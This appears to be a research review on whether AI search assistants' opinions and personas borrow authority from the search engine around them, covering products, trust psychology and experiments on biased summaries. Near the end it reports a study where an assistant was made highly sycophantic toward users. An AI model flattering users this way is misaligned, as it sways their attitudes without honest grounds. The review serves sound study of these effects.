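# Do an AI persona's opinions gain authority from the search engine around it?

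## What a search assistant's answer contains, and what the question asks

A search assistant is a conversational AI system that is built into a search engine or browser, or that searches the web before it answers. For about twenty-five years, a web search mostly returned a ranked list of links, and the user opened a few of them and worked out an answer. A search assistant writes the answer, usually in a few paragraphs with links. Its language model can also give a verdict on two phones or advice on how to vote in a local referendum, which a list of links does not contain.

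One answer can mix two kinds of sentence. A sourced statement is one that the answer takes from a retrieved page and credits to that page. An assistant's opinion is a judgement, recommendation or stance that doesn't appear on any cited page. "Opinion" here refers only to the text, whether or not the system believes anything. Many assistants also have a persona, a stable character presented through a name, tone, traits and the use of "I". The question is whether readers give a persona's opinions more weight because a search engine surrounds them, and in particular whether they take those opinions for things the search engine found.

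### The products in late 2026

Google runs two of the main products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that answer the user's query on the search results page. AI Mode is a chat where users can ask follow-up questions. Google opened it as an experiment for paying US subscribers in March 2025. It was an ordinary tab in Search by that May, when Google published *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025). *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press guide, reports that it had more than 75 million daily users by February 2026.

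Moving from search results to chat takes little effort. On phones, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the user selects "Show more" under an AI Overview and types into a bar marked "Ask anything". The conversation then continues in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the original search. Google's *Just ask anything* calls this "one fluid experience".

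During 2026 Google shortened the route further. In May it redesigned the search box to merge AI and web search. Its head of search, Liz Reid, told NPR that the change brought "the best of web and the best of AI together", in a story carried by GBH (2026). By the end of August, some Overviews on desktop opened fully expanded with the question bar already in view (Kerns, 2026, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*). In late November, a button on the home page began to switch the whole page between Search and AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*). But that month Google was also testing results pages without the AI Mode tab and without the follow-up bar (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*). Users cannot turn AI Overviews off, but after a search they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links.

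Microsoft's Copilot writes answers in the Bing search engine and also sits in a sidebar of the Edge browser, where it can summarise the page a user has open. Microsoft renamed Bing's Copilot Search answer box "AI Overviews" in the autumn of 2026 and by late November was testing a return to the Copilot name, according to *Bing Testing Renaming AI Overviews To Copilot Search Again* (Schwartz, 2026). *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google took the name of its Gemini model out of AI Mode's header in November. These branding decisions bear directly on the question because the same text can appear under "Copilot", which names a character, or "AI Overviews", which names a feature of a results page.

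With three other products, the user starts by talking to the assistant. ChatGPT search, from OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, are chatbots that search the web when a request seems to need it. Grok also draws on posts from the social network X. Perplexity built its product around web search from the start and puts numbered links in its answers. Users of these three may never see a results page, so any authority the assistant gains from search has to come from users seeing it search and from the links.

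### How an assistant builds an answer

Google's products serve as the example here because Google has published a fairly detailed account of the process. Other search assistants follow the same general sequence (search, read, write, link), though details differ.

The system first rewrites the question. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates a set of related queries and runs them at the same time. Someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds may trigger searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Rijo reports that Nick Fox, a Google executive, said a single request can produce tens, hundreds or even thousands of sub-queries.

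Google's ranking systems then fetch pages from the search index, and AI Mode adds material from Google's own databases, including its Knowledge Graph (a database of facts) and shopping listings. Outsiders dispute which system fetches the pages. Experiments by a marketing agency, DEJAN, suggested that AI Mode relies on a retrieval system that is faster than full Search but returns lower-quality results. Google has not confirmed this. If DEJAN is right, readers who trust AI Mode because it has "Google's results" behind it are trusting slightly different results from the ones they know.

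The model then writes. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation: the model composes its text with the retrieved pages in front of it, instead of relying only on what it absorbed in training. It still has what it absorbed in training, though, and can add to, merge or misread the pages. Google says it trains AI Mode's model with rewards for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material backs up. Rewards of this kind shift the odds without guaranteeing any particular sentence, and the company concedes that AI Mode may sometimes present inaccurate information with confidence. (How often real products get things wrong is a matter for the audits discussed later.)

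Last, the system attaches links, which Google says lead to pages that "support the information in the response". That phrase covers the response as a whole and doesn't specify which page supports which sentence. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that assesses technology for families, observed that both Google features cite sources inline and format their responses in a consistent visual style. Apart from any link, a sentence taken from a page can therefore look the same as one for which the model made up its own grounds. Google announced more visible links and more context about sources in May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and clearer links again in October (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). These changes help readers judge cited pages, but not sentences that have no source page.

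### Where opinion enters

Opinion can enter before the assistant recommends anything. In the lawn example, if the model leaves out the search for chemical-free methods, the answer will lean towards herbicides even if every sentence in it has a source. Opinion can also enter when someone or something decides whether three enthusiastic blog posts outweigh one cautious official page. Adjectives such as "modest" or "alarming" tilt the answer further. Next come inferences, where the model combines facts into a conclusion found on none of the pages, and finally open judgements and recommendations.

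Small changes to a question can change several parts of the answer at once. NHS Knowledge and Library Services reports that librarians in the British health service tested AI Overviews and found that minor rewording changed the emphasis and the sources. They also found that repeating the same question produced summaries that varied in tone. Google acknowledges that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different answers.

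In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), under the heading "Opinionated Responses", Google says it designed AI Mode to avoid responses that readers could interpret as "taking a position on a disputed topic". It adds that an answer may reflect an imbalance on the web if most pages lean one way, and that AI Mode may appear to take on a "persona" if a user prompts it to. Google calls this a known limitation of language models and says it tries to limit it. The company kept this passage when AI Mode left the experimental stage. The passage describes what Google intends, not how AI Mode has been measured to behave, and its neutrality policy is about disputed topics, which leaves out many everyday judgments, such as which restaurant to choose, which laptop to buy or whether a rash needs a doctor. Google's help page for AI Mode suggests "asking for different opinions" as a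 way to double-check a response. The same page describes a feature that tailors suggestions to a user's past searches and map activity, which makes those suggestions hard to trace to any web page.

Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, pointed out in GBH's story that a shopper who asks an AI system to find a pair of trainers may not know whether it picked the best offer or a shop that had paid to appear.

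### An invented example

Suppose a user asks, "Should my city ban cars from its centre?" The answer in the table is invented, including its figures and the pages it cites.

| Sentence in the answer | Type | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "About 40,000 cars enter the centre on a weekday." (link to the council's traffic count) | Fact | Sourced statement: the council's page gives the figure |
| "A comparable city that closed its centre to cars cut nitrogen dioxide there by a fifth." (link to a newspaper) | Fact | Sourced statement, except that the newspaper does not call the two cities comparable |
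| "A ban would probably improve your city's air by a similar amount." | Inference | No page: the model extends the other city's result |
| "Cleaner air matters more than longer journeys for drivers." | Judgement | No page: assistant's opinion |
| "I'd go ahead with a ban, starting with the streets around the market." | Recommendation | No page: assistant's opinion, in the persona's "I" |

The inference is harder to classify. It is a factual claim that air-quality monitors could one day prove wrong, unlike the judgement that clean air matters more than driving time. But a reader who believes that the search engine found a forecast for their city is mistaken, and that is the mistake that matters for this report's question.

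A sourced statement differs from an opinion in where it comes from, not in whether it concerns facts or values. If a campaign group's page called for a ban starting around the market, and the answer credited the proposal to that group, the recommendation would become a sourced statement but remain just as contestable. Two accurate facts can also carry a slant. The model might have left out a report it retrieved on another city, where traffic moved to the ring road, and the reader could not tell this from the screen. The word "comparable" has a similar effect, because the whole inference depends on it and it appears in a sentence with a link.

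### Three claims inside one question

"Do the opinions gain authority from the search engine?" bundles together at least three claims:

1. Trust in search passes to the assistant.
2. Citations lend weight to unsourced sentences nearby.
3. Readers mistake the assistant's opinions for retrieved findings.

Confusion about where advice came from and trust carried over from the search engine can occur separately. A reader might know that the advice to start around the market is the assistant's own, and follow it because they expect a Google product to be right. Trust has then passed from search to assistant, which psychologists call trust transfer. Another reader might wrongly assume that the advice came from the council's report and reject it anyway. The claim about citations doesn't depend on a famous search engine, since two links at the top of a paragraph might make its last sentence look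 researched in any chat window.

All three could also fail. People who come to a search page for facts may balk at "I'd go ahead", and links give doubtful readers something to check. But in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot in Edge and found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy without participants feeling a need to check them. This was a small interview study with an information task and a planning task. The finding applies to answers as a whole, since the study did not separate sourced sentences from unsourced ones.

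Public argument about AI summaries has done little to settle the matter. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 600 articles by Google, technology journalists and search marketers, which found that the articles largely left out the experience of ordinary users.

### What a direct test would look like

An experiment could show randomly assigned readers the same opinion, such as the recommendation on the car ban, in one of four versions. Half the readers would see it in a search setting, with a search box, a familiar logo and cited links, and half would see it on a plain page. Within each half, some would get the opinion from a named persona that uses "I", and the rest would get it as impersonal text. The experimenters would then measure where readers think the recommendation came from (a web page, several pages, the assistant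 itself, or no idea), how far they agree with it, and whether they check it by opening links or searching again.

Let A stand for average agreement in each version. The lift that the search setting gives to a persona's opinion is

A(search, persona) − A(plain, persona)

and the lift it gives to impersonal text is

A(search, no persona) − A(plain, no persona).

In an invented example on a seven-point scale, the search setting might raise the persona's opinion from 4.1 to 4.6 and the impersonal one from 4.2 to 4.5. The persona's opinion gains 0.5 points and the impersonal one 0.3, so only the difference of 0.2 is specific to the persona. Any text in that position would gain the other 0.3. Detecting a difference between two gains takes many more participants than detecting a single gain, which may be one reason to expect such studies to be rare.

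A rise in agreement would not by itself show what caused it. If agreement rises mainly among readers who credit the recommendation to a web page, their mistake about its origin is a plausible explanation, although people who already agree with a view may also be readier to believe that it has a source. If agreement rises equally among readers who correctly name the assistant, trust transfer fits better. Testing the role of citations requires two further versions that keep the search setting but remove the links, because otherwise the logo and the links appear together and their effects can't be separated. Readers should be asked where a sentence came from only after agreement and checking have been measured, since the question may prompt them to start checking.

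No published experiment appears to have used this full design. Existing experiments vary the search setting, the citations or the persona, usually one at a time, and many measure how much people trust the whole answer rather than where they think a single sentence came from.

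## Why authority might pass from search engine to persona, and why it might not

Without such an experiment, psychological theory is the best guide to what might happen. Most of the relevant theories predate search assistants. Researchers developed them by studying online shops, ranked links, news sites and flight simulators, so each has to be adapted somewhat to apply to a chat window. Some also predict opposite results.

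### Trust transfer

Trust transfer occurs when people trust something unfamiliar because it appears connected to something they already trust. In an experiment in Stewart's *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003), a link from one website to another made people more likely to think that the two organisations did business together and were alike. Those impressions increased their trust in the linked site, and people who trusted it more were more willing to buy from it.

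Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, give a reason for this. When several things look like one group, people form a quick impression of the group and fit new information to it. In their experiment, people shopped for a laptop on the websites of a trusted computing magazine and an unknown seller. In a pretest with 114 participants, those who saw a link between the sites rated perceived interaction (how much the two organisations seemed to deal with each other) 7.59 points higher than those who saw none. Calling the other site a partner instead of an advertiser made a difference of only 1.80 points, and later research on such links found no effect of that wording. Perceived interaction predicted trust in the seller, but perceived similarity did not.

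The theory predicts that a search assistant gains more trust the more it looks like part of the search engine. AI Mode opens from Google's results page and carries Google's name, so it should gain more than an unfamiliar chatbot that searches the web. Copilot has a separate name, so it may gain a little less from Bing than a box headed "AI Overviews" would. The same reasoning might apply within a paragraph, where readers who see the answer as one unit could extend their trust in the cited sentences to the uncited ones. Stewart's experiments did not test anything that small.

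Applying the theory here has two problems. It describes first impressions of something unknown, but by late 2026 many people have used an AI assistant and can judge it from experience. And Stewart measured trust in a shop, including willingness to buy from it, which is quite different from accepting a view on whether a city should ban cars. The effect might also run in reverse. Stewart and Zhang considered whether a well-known site loses trust when people reach it from an unknown one, and a run of bad AI answers could similarly make people think less of the search engine.

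### Trust in the order of results

People may trust a search engine only to put useful pages first. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as the students looked up answers on Google. For some students, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results. Separate judges decided which results looked more relevant.

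With Google's normal order, when the first result was the more relevant of the top two, students who clicked only one of them chose the first 19 times out of 20. When the second was more relevant, they chose the second 2 times out of 7. With the top two results swapped, they still clicked a less relevant first result 10 times and a more relevant second result 7 times. Joachims and colleagues called this "trust bias". The numbers are small, and this phase of the study had usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students.

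*In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), by an overlapping team, also found that students strongly favoured higher links even when their descriptions looked less relevant. When the researchers deliberately worsened the ranking, students examined it more closely but succeeded less often.

Two later studies make the finding look narrower than the paper's title suggests. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016 (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Position still had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance mattered much more for what they clicked. About half of those who saw the results in reverse order clicked the bottom one, which Google had ranked first. Most of the students took courses related to library and information management, so they may have been unusually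 careful searchers.

The other study, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman's *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (2024), measured trust directly in three experiments with 3,196 people in total. The experiments used questions about Covid-19 and put the accurate results in random order. Participants clicked one result and then rated how trustworthy a result was. They clicked higher results more often but did not trust them more. Williams-Ceci and colleagues call Pan's title misleading, because the students in that study trusted Google to put the most relevant results first, and nobody had asked whether they believed the content of those results.

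I think this distinction weakens the most obvious argument for authority passing to the assistant. People will probably read an AI summary at the top of the page first, but the evidence on ranking gives little reason to expect them to believe it more because of its position. Users of a ranked list can also skip the first link and try the second, so this research can't show how people treat a chat answer, which has no visible alternatives beside it.

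### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) includes it in a wider theory of how people judge credibility online. In this theory, a feature of the technology provides a cue, the cue triggers a rule of thumb, and the reader uses the rule to judge the content's quality and then its credibility. The model's name stands for four kinds of feature: modality (such as text or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability.

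Sundar's main evidence for the machine heuristic is an experiment in which participants rated identical online news stories as better when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. Sundar suggests that people expected a machine to select stories without ideological bias.

On a search page, the logo, the search box and the numbered links could trigger the same rule, making "I'd go ahead with a ban" look like the output of a calculation. A link to a council's website could also trigger the authority heuristic, the rule of thumb that official sources are right, and readers might then trust parts of the paragraph that the council's page doesn't support. "Most reviewers prefer this laptop" could trigger the bandwagon heuristic, the rule of thumb that a popular choice is a good one. The bandwagon effect may be powerful, since participants in the news experiment rated stories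 most highly when other users had supposedly picked them.

But the computer in that experiment only chose stories that journalists had written. A search assistant also writes, and a reader who trusts a machine to choose news fairly may not trust it to weigh clean air against longer journeys.

The model also fits poorly with the claim that readers mistake opinions for retrieved findings. Sundar notes that online information often passes through several layers (a friend forwards a post that quotes a newspaper that used a wire report) and that readers may treat the most visible layer as the source. Young people, for example, may think of Google News as the source of a story. If the same happens with a search assistant, readers would credit the council's traffic count to Copilot, which is the opposite mistake from crediting Copilot's advice to the council.

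### Automation bias and calibration

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

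| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid failed to mention | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid ignored all six of its wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Still, the aid improved performance overall, so relying on it was not foolish. The harm came from relying on it when a glance at the gauges would have shown it was wrong.

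Experience does not seem to remove the bias. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in a related simulator trial shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they said afterwards that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed this research in 2010, found the bias in both experts and novices and linked it to how people divide their attention.

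A search assistant can cause similar errors. A reader who doesn't notice that the answer left out a report on displaced traffic has made something like an error of omission. One who accepts the forecast of cleaner air without opening a link may be making an error of commission. The comparison works less well for pure judgements, because the students had gauges that showed the right answer, while no instrument can show that a car ban is the wrong choice. A joystick task also took up much of the students' attention, whereas someone reading about local transport usually has time to check.

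Automation bias can occur without a search engine. If people accept a chatbot's advice because checking it takes effort, they may accept it just as readily on a page with no search engine. High acceptance of a search assistant's opinions would therefore not show that the search engine made them more authoritative.

Trust is calibrated when people trust a system as much as it deserves. In a 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See added that trust can be more or less specific, because people may trust all parts of a system equally or some parts more than others. This matters for answers that mix sourced statements with the assistant's own inferences. Suppose an answer contains eight sourced statements, each with a 95% chance of being right, and two of the assistant's own forecasts, each with a 50% chance. The average chance of being right is 86%. A reader who gives every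 sentence 86% confidence is calibrated on average, but trusts the forecasts far too much and the sourced statements slightly too little.

Skitka's results suggest that how much people say they trust a system may not predict how they will act. On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated it but still followed most of its wrong instructions. If users say in a survey that they are wary of AI answers, that is therefore weak evidence that they check those answers.

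### Reasons for authority not to pass

A visible character may reduce the authority that the search page adds. Sundar expects a human-like appearance to weaken the machine heuristic, because readers then presume less objectivity. Wording such as "I'd go ahead" may also remind readers that the advice comes from the assistant and not from a web page. If so, the search setting would add less authority to a persona's opinion than to the same opinion in impersonal text, and fewer readers would mistake the opinion for a finding.

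However, Sundar thinks a human-like presence may increase credibility on social and emotional matters, where objectivity is less important. A persona might therefore lose authority when it recommends a laptop but gain some when it advises on a quarrel with a friend. Language alone can create this sense of presence, so removing the name and avatar may not make the system seem like a neutral machine again.

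The meaning of "machine" may also have changed since 2008. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who watched the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In a second study, with 604 participants, the machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves, whereas the simple version of the machine heuristic would predict more trust. This is probably because the video described how models generate text, which may make people think of a fallible program instead of a neutral calculator. However, the videos were about language models in general and did not give any assistant a persona.

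An AI label could also lower trust. People on average rate a text as slightly less credible when they think an AI wrote it, and many users know that language models make things up. But if a label lowers agreement equally on a search page and a plain page, the search setting's effect on agreement stays the same. A general warning about AI might also make readers doubt sourced statements as well as opinions, since one of the warning banners that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested lowered trust in accurate search results.

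Finally, users may discount the views of a commercial product. Someone who knows that Google sells advertising has a reason to be suspicious when its assistant recommends a particular pair of trainers. But a user who thinks the recommendation came from an independent review does not have that reason, so confusion about sources could make users less suspicious.

### What would count for and against each claim

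In the table below, a finding of no difference counts against a claim only if the experiment had enough participants to detect one.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in search passes to the assistant | Readers agree more with the same opinion on a search page than on a plain page, even without citations and even when they know that the opinion is the assistant's | The search page makes no difference, or only readers who credit the opinion to a web page agree more |
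| Citations lend weight to unsourced sentences nearby | Adding links to the other sentences raises agreement with an opinion that has no link, including in an ordinary chat window | The links raise belief only in the sentences that carry them, or make the unlinked opinion look weaker |
| Readers mistake the assistant's opinions for retrieved findings | Readers often say that the opinion came from a web page, and do so more on a search page than on a plain one | Readers usually name the assistant as the source, or make the mistake equally often in both settings |

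## Experiments on opinions shown in a search setting

Researchers began testing whether a search page can change opinions years before search engines wrote their own answers. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments in which 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India saw search results that ranked pages favouring one candidate above pages favouring another. The rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some demographic groups.

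These percentages are easy to misread. Epstein's measure is the growth in a candidate's support relative to where it started:

shift = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

If 100 voters start out evenly split, a shift of 39% means that about 20 of them change sides.

The opinions in these experiments came from web pages, and the search engine only influenced which pages people read. The results are therefore better evidence about exposure than about authority. This is consistent with Williams-Ceci and colleagues' finding that people click higher-ranked results more often but don't trust them more.

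### Answer boxes and voice assistants

Three later experiments came closer to the present question because a verdict seemed to come from the search engine itself. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran them with 1,736 US participants and reported them in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. In the first two, participants read short neutral biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010. The researchers chose this election because Americans knew almost nothing about either candidate. Participants said how they would vote, spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google with real search results, and then answered again.

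Some participants also saw a box above the results. One version began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and then quoted criticism of Abbott and linked to the page containing the quote. The opening verdict was not part of the quotation, so the box mixed something very like an assistant's opinion with sourced statements, though it had no persona.

In the first experiment, with 421 people, the search results favoured the same candidate as the box. Support for that candidate grew by 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who saw the box clicked fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25. In the second experiment, with 177 people, the results below the box alternated evenly between the candidates, and the box shifted votes by 38.6%.

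In that second experiment, participants' impressions of the candidates, and how much they liked and trusted them, did not reliably shift toward the favoured candidate. Epstein and colleagues think this makes sense because the box contained hardly any information. The result also leaves several possible explanations for the vote shift. People may have deferred to the search engine, taken the only hint on the page because they had no other basis for choosing, or guessed what the researchers wanted.

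The third experiment removed the results page. Its 1,138 participants chose questions from a list and heard a simulated voice assistant answer them. The questions were about two other Australian politicians, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. One answer said that "according to recent media reports" Morrison wanted closer relations with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Other participants heard the same answer with the names swapped. A single answer shifted votes by 43.8%, four answers by 59.5% and six by 65.8%. The answers were invented claims of fact, so the experiment did not test the effect of an assistant's opinions.

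Noticing the slant went with a larger shift in some settings and a smaller one in others. With biased rankings, people who noticed it moved further towards the favoured candidate. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to trust in algorithms, but people who noticed the slant may also have read more of the slanted pages. With the box above balanced results, people who noticed the slant moved much less (12.5% against 44.4% for everyone else), but there were only 23 of them. In the voice experiment, people who noticed the slant shifted much less than the rest after hearing four slanted answers (21.7% against 75.0%), but by almost the same amount after hearing six.

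The size of these effects probably depends on how little the participants knew. On a ten-point scale of familiarity, they rated Morrison 1.14 and Shorten 1.05. They also voted minutes after seeing the slanted material, with no campaign or friends to pull them the other way. Epstein and colleagues nevertheless estimate that biased answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in a US national election, a figure that assumes real undecided voters would respond as these participants did. The argument has reached lawmakers: Epstein (2023), in *America’s Digital Shield*, attached the 2015 paper to testimony for a US Senate hearing. (Alerts can weaken the effect of biased rankings, which is a matter for the section on layouts and warnings.)

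### A search assistant that takes sides

Among early studies, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) has the design closest to a direct test. The researchers built a search assistant and gave it opinions, but first they tested a neutral version. In that experiment, 115 US participants researched universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities), then wrote a short essay. One group used a list of links. The other two used a GPT-4 chat system that answered from the same balanced collection of documents, either with or without links to its sources.

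Sharma and colleagues found that chat led people to ask more one-sided questions. The share of queries that leaned towards a person's existing view exceeded the share that leaned against it by 1.5 percentage points with the list of links, 15.0 with chat and 16.2 with chat plus references. Participants' attitudes hardly changed in any group. But when they read two new articles afterwards, one on each side, chat users showed a stronger preference for the one they agreed with than link-list users did. Adding references to chat made no detectable difference, although a modest one could easily go undetected in groups of fewer than 40 people.

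In the second experiment, 148 new participants used an assistant that either shared their view or opposed it. Sharma and colleagues compared them with the 75 people who had used the neutral chat versions earlier. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 213, but the groups add up to 223.) When the assistant agreed with them, people's queries leaned towards their own view by 42.9 points, compared with 15.6 when it was neutral. Their attitudes also hardened by 0.27 points on a six-point scale, though the difference from the neutral group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

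The attitudes of people who used the assistant that disagreed with them moved 0.08 points in their original direction, which is indistinguishable from no change. Their essays did become more balanced, perhaps because they wrote from the material in front of them. If a search setting gave an assistant's opinions strong authority, the opposing assistant should have pulled attitudes towards its side, but it didn't do so in sessions of about 20 minutes on familiar American controversies.

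Participants also rated the opposing assistant as biased against them, but their bias ratings for the agreeing assistant were not reliably higher than for the neutral one. Readers may therefore be most likely to mistake an opinion for neutral information when they already hold it.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from the opinions the assistant expressed, because Sharma and colleagues both removed documents from one side of the debate and instructed the model to slant its answers. An assistant that read balanced documents and then gave its own opinion might have had a different effect. In pilot studies with very strong instructions, the assistant repeated its opinions instead of answering questions, and users quickly lost interest. The researchers then weakened the instructions, so the main experiment tested only a moderately opinionated assistant.

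### The same text with and without an AI label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the text the same and changed how it appeared. In March and April 2024 they showed answers to nine queries to 4,927 US adults. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and the harms of climate change. All the answers came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews.

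Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups. The comparison group saw the answers without links and learned that generative AI had written them. A second group saw the same words laid out as a featured snippet, the box in which Google traditionally quotes a web page, and the researchers told them that AI had not created the text. The other four groups saw AI answers with one addition each: reference links, coloured highlighting of uncertain statements, a note on how many users found such answers helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works.

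After each answer, participants rated on seven-point scales whether it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and whether they would share it with an interested friend. The table gives each group's average difference from the plain AI answer.

| Version of the answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 (p = 0.27) | +0.14 (p = 0.02) |
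| AI answer with references | +0.09 (p = 0.03) | +0.12 (p = 0.04) |
| AI answer with uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 (p < 0.01) | −0.18 (p < 0.01) |
| AI answer with user feedback | +0.02 (p = 0.64) | +0.02 (p = 0.68) |
| AI answer with an explanation | −0.01 (p = 0.77) | +0.01 (p = 0.85) |

The p-values come from a randomization check, in which Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often chance alone gave a difference as large as the real one. The check matters most for the first row, which covers a headline finding from their main analysis, that people trusted the ordinary search result significantly more than the AI answer. A gap that large appeared in 27% of the reshuffles. The main analysis probably overstated the certainty of this result because it treated each person's nine ratings as independent.

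The finding on sharing did pass the check. There is fair evidence that the AI label made people a little less willing to pass the text on, but only weak evidence that it lowered their trust. Even taken at face value, 0.04 points on a seven-point scale is tiny. The layout also changed along with the label, so the snippet's familiar look may account for part of the difference.

References raised trust slightly, and one bad link did not measurably reduce that trust. Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in these answers differed by only 0.02 points from trust in answers with valid links, which is within chance. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each question but showed no sign of noticing the bad links. Because the researchers replaced only one link per answer, the result shows that readers miss a single faulty reference.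 It does not show whether they would trust an answer as much if all its sources were invented. Participants also rated whole answers, so the ratings cannot show whether a link raises trust in an unsourced sentence next to it, which is a question for the citation experiments.

The highlighting marked individual sentences green if Google had found similar content on the web, and orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both, so most of the average drop appears to come from the orange-only answers. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low. But no one saw green alone, so the experiment can't show how highlighting only well-supported sentences affects trust.

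The last two additions, user feedback and an explanation of the feature, had no average effect on trust. But trust was 0.21 points lower when the feedback note said that few users found the answers helpful than when it said that most did. The explanation, which Li and Aral adapted from Google's description of the feature, raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Frequent users of AI, college graduates and people with jobs in technology trusted AI answers more to begin with, but references raised trust more among people without a degree.

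### Summaries that give only one side

Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, but not whether it changed their minds. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 US adults an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants' pages also had an AI summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

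The summaries used only the headlines and short descriptions on the same page. They contained no recommendations or "I think". They were slanted because they left out one side, which a reader could find a few lines further down.

Attitudes still moved towards the summary. Compared with people who saw the same page without a summary, those who read about benefits became more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and those who read about harms became less favourable by 0.27, each a little under 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Summaries of harms also changed people's intentions, such as whether they would drink raw milk, by 0.21 standard deviations and their support for policies by 0.23. The effects of the benefit summaries on both were small enough to be chance.

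A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, though the difference was clear only for summaries of harms. Most of the effect on attitudes remained when the summary appeared among the other results. Placement didn't measurably change intentions or policy support.

Xu and colleagues checked whether people who saw a summary simply spent longer on the page, and found that they didn't. The test was rather artificial. Participants had not chosen to search for the topic and could not click on anything, and their median time to finish the whole study was under five minutes. The researchers did not measure whether the new attitudes lasted until the next day.

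A more recent experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), posted in August, separated what an assistant tells people from how it talks to them. It tested attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The search material was either for or against the system, and the assistant's tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering or deferential). The slant of the material strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. Because each slant was paired with each tone, the slant can't explain the effect of tone. This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that an assistant's manner matters in a search setting, though a flattering tone is not the same as a persona with opinions.

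### How people can trust AI text less and still follow it

An AI label seems, if anything, to lower trust, yet AI summaries change attitudes. Both can be true, partly because the experiments made different comparisons. Li and Aral compared the same text with and without the label, while Xu and colleagues compared a page that had a summary with one that didn't. Suppose that a summary with no label would shift readers' attitudes by 0.40 points, and that the label reduces that shift by a tenth. The labeled summary would still shift them by 0.36 points. A label would have to remove nearly all of a text's influence to stop it from changing attitudes, and the reduction that Li and Aral measured was slight.

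A text can also influence people without their deciding to trust it. Someone who has just read a summary giving four reasons why raw milk is dangerous will recall those reasons more easily than the benefits lower down the page, even if they doubt the summary. The results on placement support this, since moving the summary to the top increased its effect on attitudes but did not change how much people said they trusted it. Skitka's flight simulator study found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour.

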